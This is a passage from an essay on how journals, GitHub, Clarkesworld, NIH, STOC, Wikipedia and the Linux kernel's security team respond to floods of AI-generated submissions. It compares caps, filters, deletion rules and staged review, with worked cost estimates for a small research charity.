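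Suppose a project accepts anyone approved by at least one of 30 partner projects. If an attacker applies to all 30, and each has a 1% chance of approving them by mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. Requiring approval from two partners lowers the chance to about 4%, provided the partners judge independently. Shared blocklists have a similar weakness, because a quarrel with one maintainer could shut a contributor out of 30 projects. A project could treat another's block as a reason to look more closely and then make its own decision, as publishers do in the Hub.

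Even an accurate list only records past behavior. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that the recent restrictions address volume but not trust. The malicious releases in both the xz attack and Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages, came from developer accounts that people already trusted. If many projects share a list, a thief who steals one approved account gains an advantage in all of them.

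### One platform with a view of most projects

GitHub hosts most open-source projects, so it can see patterns that publishers can piece together only through the Hub. It can count how many requests an account opens in a day across the whole site, and it may be able to link accounts through information that maintainers never see, such as network addresses. In June 2026 GitHub was exploring cross-project controls, including limits on how fast people can send requests. It also planned to let contributors pass a project's cap automatically if they had an older account, belonged to a relevant organisation or had previously had a request merged in that project.

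Cross-project controls would help most against the prolific accounts that Lamb describes. They might also catch some accounts that looked like one-time senders in the study by Raskin and colleagues, since an account with one labelled request there may have sent dozens to other projects.

However, the number of projects an account contacts is a poor test by itself. A security researcher may find the same flaw in 100 projects and send each a fix, and a library's developer may help its users adopt a new version. If two accounts each sent 40 requests across 25 projects, and maintainers merged 34 from the first but only one from the second, a limit that took results into account would restrict only the second. It would also need to ignore unanswered requests, so that contributors aren't penalized for maintainers' backlogs.

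GitHub can also change the rules for all the projects it hosts at once, whereas a publisher can't change them for its competitors' journals. Some projects use an automatic process called pull_request_target, which can give a stranger's code access to the project's passwords if the maintainers set it up carelessly. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date for blocking this process in all public projects that don't explicitly allow it. GitHub had postponed the change by a month and let projects see in advance which of their processes it would stop.

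That power makes projects dependent on a company with its own interests. GitHub sells Copilot, whose agent opens pull requests, so strict limits on agents could reduce Copilot's use. GitHub also has some reason to set limits, because the site becomes less valuable when maintainers give up or leave. Its record so far is mixed, since it counts Copilot's pull requests towards a contributor's cap but has let people post Copilot-drafted issues without marking them as such.

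An outside check would make that conflict less worrying. GitHub could publish how many requests each control stops, broken down by coding agent, and let researchers test whether Copilot gets the same treatment as its rivals. It could also let people appeal its restrictions, since a mistaken site-wide limit would be worse for them than being on one project's blocklist.

GitHub could give projects most of the benefit without deciding for them. It could show next to each new pull request how many projects the sender has contacted that month and what share of their answered requests maintainers have merged. DataFusion could then automatically close requests from accounts that have contacted more than 20 projects with almost nothing merged, while a small project that wants more contributors could ignore the numbers.

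## Grant funders, conferences, encyclopedias and security teams

Other gatekeepers face the same problem as journals and software projects. Since 2023, a fiction magazine, a medical research funder, a computer science conference, Wikipedia and the developers of the Linux kernel have changed their rules in response to machine-generated submissions. Their rules differ greatly, mostly because a wrong decision has different consequences for each of them.

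### Clarkesworld closes and reopens

*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine that pays by the word and reads stories from anyone, stopped taking submissions on 20 February 2023. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had received about 500 machine-written stories that month. He attributed these more to online advice about making quick money than to would-be novelists.

Clarke explained publicly why he disliked several of the defences described earlier. He thought a submission fee would drive away too many real authors. Identity checks cost more than a magazine could afford, and because they didn't work everywhere, requiring them would in effect ban writers from some countries. Taking stories only from people who had submitted before would shut out new writers, which he considered unacceptable. He also found programs for detecting AI text unreliable.

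The magazine reopened in March. Clarke had written its submission software himself, and he added checks that he compared to a spam filter. He kept the details secret so that senders couldn't work around them. Suspicious stories go to the back of the queue instead of being rejected automatically, so a wrongly flagged author waits longer but can still sell the story. The extra reading is manageable because an experienced editor can often turn down a bad story after a page. Clarke described the filter only in general terms, so outsiders can't judge its accuracy.

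### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the world's medical research, capped the number of applications an investigator can submit. NIH had seen individual investigators submit large numbers of applications, some of which they may have generated with AI tools, and had evidence that such tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications. NIH accepted that AI can make applications easier to prepare, but argued in the Federal Register (2025) that rapid mass submission by one person may unfairly strain its review process.

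Starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline, NIH accepts at most six applications per lead investigator per calendar year. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*, the limit covers new applications, renewals, revisions and resubmissions, including those that several investigators lead together. Training grants and conference grants are exempt. An application counts toward the year in which an advisory council is due to consider it, so one sent late in 2025 can count toward the 2026 limit.

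At the same time, NIH adopted a second rule that an application does not count as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. The cap is much easier to enforce because NIH only has to count names. To apply the second rule, NIH has to judge how much of a text came from a machine, and honest applicants who used AI to tidy their English may worry about how NIH will judge their application.

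Both rules remain in effect, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*. It is unclear how much the cap has reduced the load, but NIH's own reasoning suggests a small effect. NIH described the share of applications from investigators who average more than six a year as relatively low. If 300 of every 10,000 applications came from 30 people who sent ten each, limiting each person to six would remove 120 applications, or 1.2%. The cap's main value is in preventing another investigator from sending 40.

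NIH's cap on applications counts resubmissions, so it may also affect careful applicants. Most NIH applications fail, and many investigators revise and resubmit them. Someone who submits three in a year and resubmits all three has reached the limit. NIH could reduce this problem by counting a resubmission as half an application, though reviewers would still have to read it.

### STOC asks authors to explain themselves

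STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its 99-member programme committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee wrote that AI had made it much easier for authors to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. A correct proof is therefore no longer enough evidence that its author can present it or answer questions about it.

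The committee voted for several changes, which it calls experiments:

- No author may appear on more than five submissions.
- Authors must give their names, so that they stand behind their work and the committee can avoid conflicts of interest more easily.
- Every submission is public, and authors must also send it to arXiv before the deadline.
- Authors must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper.
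- Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

Publishing submissions discourages people from sending rushed drafts. It also lets reviewers put a paper into an AI tool without breaking confidentiality, which isn't possible at most journals. Because of arXiv's endorsement rule, an outsider may have to find an endorser before submitting to STOC. Authors can ask the committee chair for an exception to any STOC rule.

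The video takes more work than a declaration and is harder to delegate. At least one author must appear on screen and give the talk, although AI may help with the slides. If no video arrives by the deadline, the committee treats the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

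That last power could be misused against a nervous speaker, or one with weak English, who understands the proof perfectly, though the committee tells reviewers to ignore production quality. An author who doesn't understand a proof might also pass by reading out a script that an AI wrote. A short live conversation would test understanding better. Ten minutes for every submission would take the committee almost 280 hours, but it could limit the conversations to papers it expects to accept and authors it doubts.

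In November 2026, after the deadline, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number and more than the committee's highest forecast, even with the new rules. If each paper gets three reviews, the committee and the outside reviewers it recruits must write nearly 5,000 reviews. That is about 50 for each committee member, compared with 24 when there were 800 papers.

The rules may still have prevented a larger flood. Two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% in the same season, but their deadlines were earlier in a year when AI was improving quickly, so comparing them with STOC tells us little about the effect of its rules. The cap can only have removed papers beyond an author's fifth. At least one author used the whole allowance, with five consecutive entries near the top of the list. This doesn't suggest that the work was weak, but five is a generous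 limit in a field where a proof used to take months.

ICLR, the AI conference that earlier tested AI feedback on reviews, set looser limits for 2027. Established authors may submit up to 20 papers, and people who have never published at a major AI conference may submit one. Submissions still tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000, according to STOC's committee. As with pull requests, a cap per person does little to limit the total when many people each submit once.

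### Wikipedia deletes first

Wikipedia publishes edits immediately, and volunteers check them afterwards. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion. In August 2025 the English-language edition let administrators skip the discussion for articles that an AI had obviously written and nobody had checked. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quoted the argument for the change, which was that bogus content must be as quick to delete as it is to generate.

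The rule, known as criterion G15, lets administrators act quickly on the worst cases and covers only a few clear signs. Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* describes one of them, wording that a chatbot addresses to its user, such as "Here is your article about". Such wording suggests that whoever posted the text hadn't read it. Another sign is citations to sources that don't exist or have nothing to do with the subject. Administrators make few mistakes with such strict tests, but anyone who proofreads the text can remove the chatbot wording in seconds. A separate guideline tells people not to generate new articles from scratch with AI, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a page by Wikipedia's volunteers.

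In March 2026 Wikipedia's editors went further and prohibited people from using AI to write or rewrite article text, except to correct their own prose or translate from another language's edition. Since September 2026 the site has also warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden formatting data. The warning gives newcomers who didn't know the rule a chance to stop before anyone has to clean up.

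Checking the text takes the most effort. Sage Ross, a longtime editor, explained in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to link a particular claim to a particular source. An editor therefore has to open each source and look for the claim. Fluent writing also used to help editors decide whom to trust, but Ross thinks AI has made it unreliable for that purpose. Promoters have an extra reason to exploit this because chatbots quickly pick up new Wikipedia edits, even to obscure articles.

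Wiki Education, a charity that helps university students edit Wikipedia as coursework, uses the detector Pangram to decide which student work to check. When it ran Pangram on years of old student work, the detector flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's release. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, has always found some mismatch between flagged text and its sources. But he was looking for faults in text he already suspected, and might have found some in other students' work too. Another instructor traced several flags to AI text that was already in the articles her students were editing, so students can be blamed for AI text they didn't add.

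Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets volunteers undo edits without reviewing each one when the editor has added AI text many times. It covers editors whom administrators have blocked or who have largely stopped editing, but volunteers must wait if a blocked editor is still appealing. The edits must match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated. Volunteers should link to a discussion that justifies the removal. An article with no other significant author can be deleted after five days if nobody objects and an uninvolved administrator has checked the case.

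Any editor can restore the removed text, but must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it. This moves the work of checking from the volunteers who want to remove bad text to whoever wants to keep the text. If one person made 300 suspect edits and each takes 15 minutes to check, a full audit takes 75 hours, while undoing them all might take one hour.

The rule for auditing a contributor, qD > (1 − q)G, explains why Wikipedia can remove edits before checking them when the Linux developers couldn't. If 90% of a habitual AI user's edits are faulty, removing them first is better unless losing a good edit does more than nine times as much harm as leaving a bad one. Losing a good edit does little harm on Wikipedia, because the site keeps the old version and nobody's program stops working. In the Linux audit, only about 10% of the changes were faulty, and removing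 a sound one could bring back a bug. But Wikipedia's readers won't know that a correct paragraph is missing if they never saw it, so restoring it depends on an editor noticing the removal.

### Duplicate security reports at the Linux kernel

Developers of large projects usually ask people to report security flaws privately, so that they can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. The Linux kernel has a private mailing list for this. When AI tools became good at finding flaws, many people began reporting the same flaws to the list. According to Afroz and colleagues, the kernel's developers responded by directing duplicate AI-generated reports away from it. They also require a person to sign off on every AI-assisted code change and an "Assisted-by" tag to record the AI's help.

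Private reporting makes duplicates worse because reporters can't see what others have sent. Suppose a popular tool finds a flaw in one run out of five, and 20 people each run it once. On average, four of them find the flaw and report it, and the developers must read all four reports before they know that they describe the same flaw. On a public list, the second person to find the flaw can search for it and see that somebody has already reported it.

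Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, but secrecy protects less when everyone has the tool that found it. An attacker who runs the tool three times has about a 49% chance of finding the flaw without reading a list. Secrecy protects more when only a skilled researcher could find the flaw, so those flaws still belong on a private list. To separate the two kinds, a project has to rely partly on reporters to say how they found a flaw, and they may not know how easily someone else could find it.

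Curl's team reached a similar compromise when it made reports of less serious flaws public. Neither project limited the number of reports per person. If a researcher with a good tool finds 30 real flaws, a limit of five leaves 25 in the software, and the researcher might publish those without warning or sell them. A security team can slow the intake of reports, as curl did by pausing for a month, but the flaws remain in the software during the pause.

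An example shows how this differs from a conference. Suppose a report takes two hours to check, and one in 100 reveals a flaw that would create 2,000 hours of work for users if nobody fixed it. Ignoring a report saves the team two hours but creates an average of 20 hours of work for users. Checking every report is therefore worthwhile, even though 99 in 100 waste the team's time. That is little comfort to the volunteers, because they do the checking and other people benefit.

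### Features that separate gatekeepers

The cases differ in five respects that any gatekeeper can consider before copying a rule.

| Gatekeeper | Quick to check? | Can it undo acceptance? | Limited places? | Cost of a wrong refusal | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarkesworld* | Often | Not once it has printed the story | Yes | The author loses a sale | Back of the queue |
| NIH | No | Only partly | Yes | A laboratory may lose its income | Cap per person |
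| STOC | No | Rarely | Yes | A delay until another conference | Cap, named authors and video |
| Wikipedia | No | Yes, in seconds | No | Readers lose some good text | Removal before review |
| Linux security team | With a working demonstration | Not applicable | No | Users remain exposed to attack | Public reporting |

A quick, reliable check makes most other rules unnecessary. If a program can confirm that a submitted demonstration crashes the software, the security team doesn't need to know who sent it or how many others that person sent. NIH has no such check for grant applications, because they describe research that nobody has done yet. It can only ask experts whether a plan sounds promising, and AI is good at writing plans that do.

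When acceptance is easy to reverse, a gatekeeper can accept work and correct mistakes later. A funder can't recover a salary it has already paid, so it has to put more effort into the decision beforehand. It can make the decision partly reversible by holding back part of the grant until the researcher reports some progress.

Caps on submissions do much less harm when places are limited. A funder with money for 40 projects and 60 excellent applications must refuse 20 of them. If a cap keeps out five of the 60, the funder can still award 40 excellent grants, although five people lose their chance. Security reports and Wikipedia articles don't compete for a fixed number of places, so a cap can mean losing a report of a real flaw or a good article.

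Caps are harder to defend when refusal affects a person's livelihood or rights. A writer whose story is rejected by one magazine can try others, but an NIH investigator may have no comparable funder. People in that position should get reasons for the refusal and a way to challenge mistakes. A public office that decides on benefits or must by law answer requests for information can't turn someone away because it has already received too many submissions, so it has to find more staff or faster ways to work.

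Finally, how a gatekeeper handles doubtful cases when time runs out depends on whether missing one valid submission could be disastrous. STOC can reject a paper it doesn't understand and leave the author to explain it better next year, but a security team that rejects a report it doesn't understand may leave a serious flaw open to attackers.

### A funder expecting twice as many applications

A small charity that funds research received 400 applications this year and expects 800 next year. It has 40 volunteer reviewers and enough money for 40 grants. Two reviewers spend two hours each on every application, so this year's applications took 1,600 hours, or 40 hours per volunteer. If nothing changes, next year's will take 3,200 hours, and the volunteers will not give more time than they did this year.

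The charity resembles NIH more than it resembles Wikipedia or a security team. It can't check a research plan by running it, it can't easily recover money, and it has few places. A young researcher may lose a job because of a wrong refusal, but no single application is so important that the charity must read everything in full. It can therefore limit the number of applications, as long as it treats each applicant fairly. It shouldn't use a writing-style detector to reject people, since many honest applicants will have used AI for help.

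Its records suggest that 500 of next year's 800 applications will come from people who send one, 120 from 60 people who send two each, and 180 from 30 people who send six each. NIH's limit of six per person would remove none. A limit of one would remove 210, but the remaining 590 would still take 2,360 hours to review.

A short first stage saves reviewers much more time. Applicants send a two-page outline, two reviewers spend ten minutes each on it, and the charity invites the best 250 to write a full application.

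| Rule | Outlines read | Full applications read | Total hours | Hours per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 800 | 3,200 | 80 |
| One application per person | None | 590 | 2,360 | 59 |
| Outlines first | 800 | 250 | 1,267 | 32 |
| Both | 590 | 250 | 1,197 | 30 |

Once the charity reads outlines first, the limit saves only 70 hours, but it is still useful because a two-page outline takes less work to generate than a full application and may attract more people. If 1,600 outlines arrived, the total would reach 1,533 hours, almost all the time the reviewers have. A limit of one or two per person stops a few senders from causing that, but it can't stop growth from new applicants. If many thousands of them arrived, the charity would need another way to choose, such as drawing lots among the eligible outlines.

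If the charity adopts both rules, it has about 400 hours to spare and can use 120 of them to check its own decisions. Each year it could choose 30 of the 340 refused outlines at random and invite those applicants to the second stage too, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If none of the 30 deserves a grant, up to about one in ten of the other refused outlines could still have deserved one. After three years with the same result, that upper limit would fall to about one in 30. If several do deserve grants, the charity should invite more people to the second stage.

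The charity could also borrow from STOC by talking to its strongest applicants. Two reviewers could spend 15 minutes with each of the best 80, using 40 hours of reviewer time in total, and ask why they chose their method and what they would do if it failed. An applicant who used AI to write a good plan and understands it will do well. But the charity would be unwise to make applications public, as STOC does with submissions, because a rival could take an unfunded idea. For the same reason, its reviewers would need applicants' permission before putting an application into an outside AI tool.

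The charity should tell applicants about the limit, the two stages and the exceptions before they start writing. For example, someone who leads a joint application for several institutions might need a second place. The charity should also give each refused applicant a short reason and let a reviewer who wasn't involved correct factual mistakes. If one refusal in 20 leads to a 20-minute check, the 340 first-stage refusals would add less than six hours of work.
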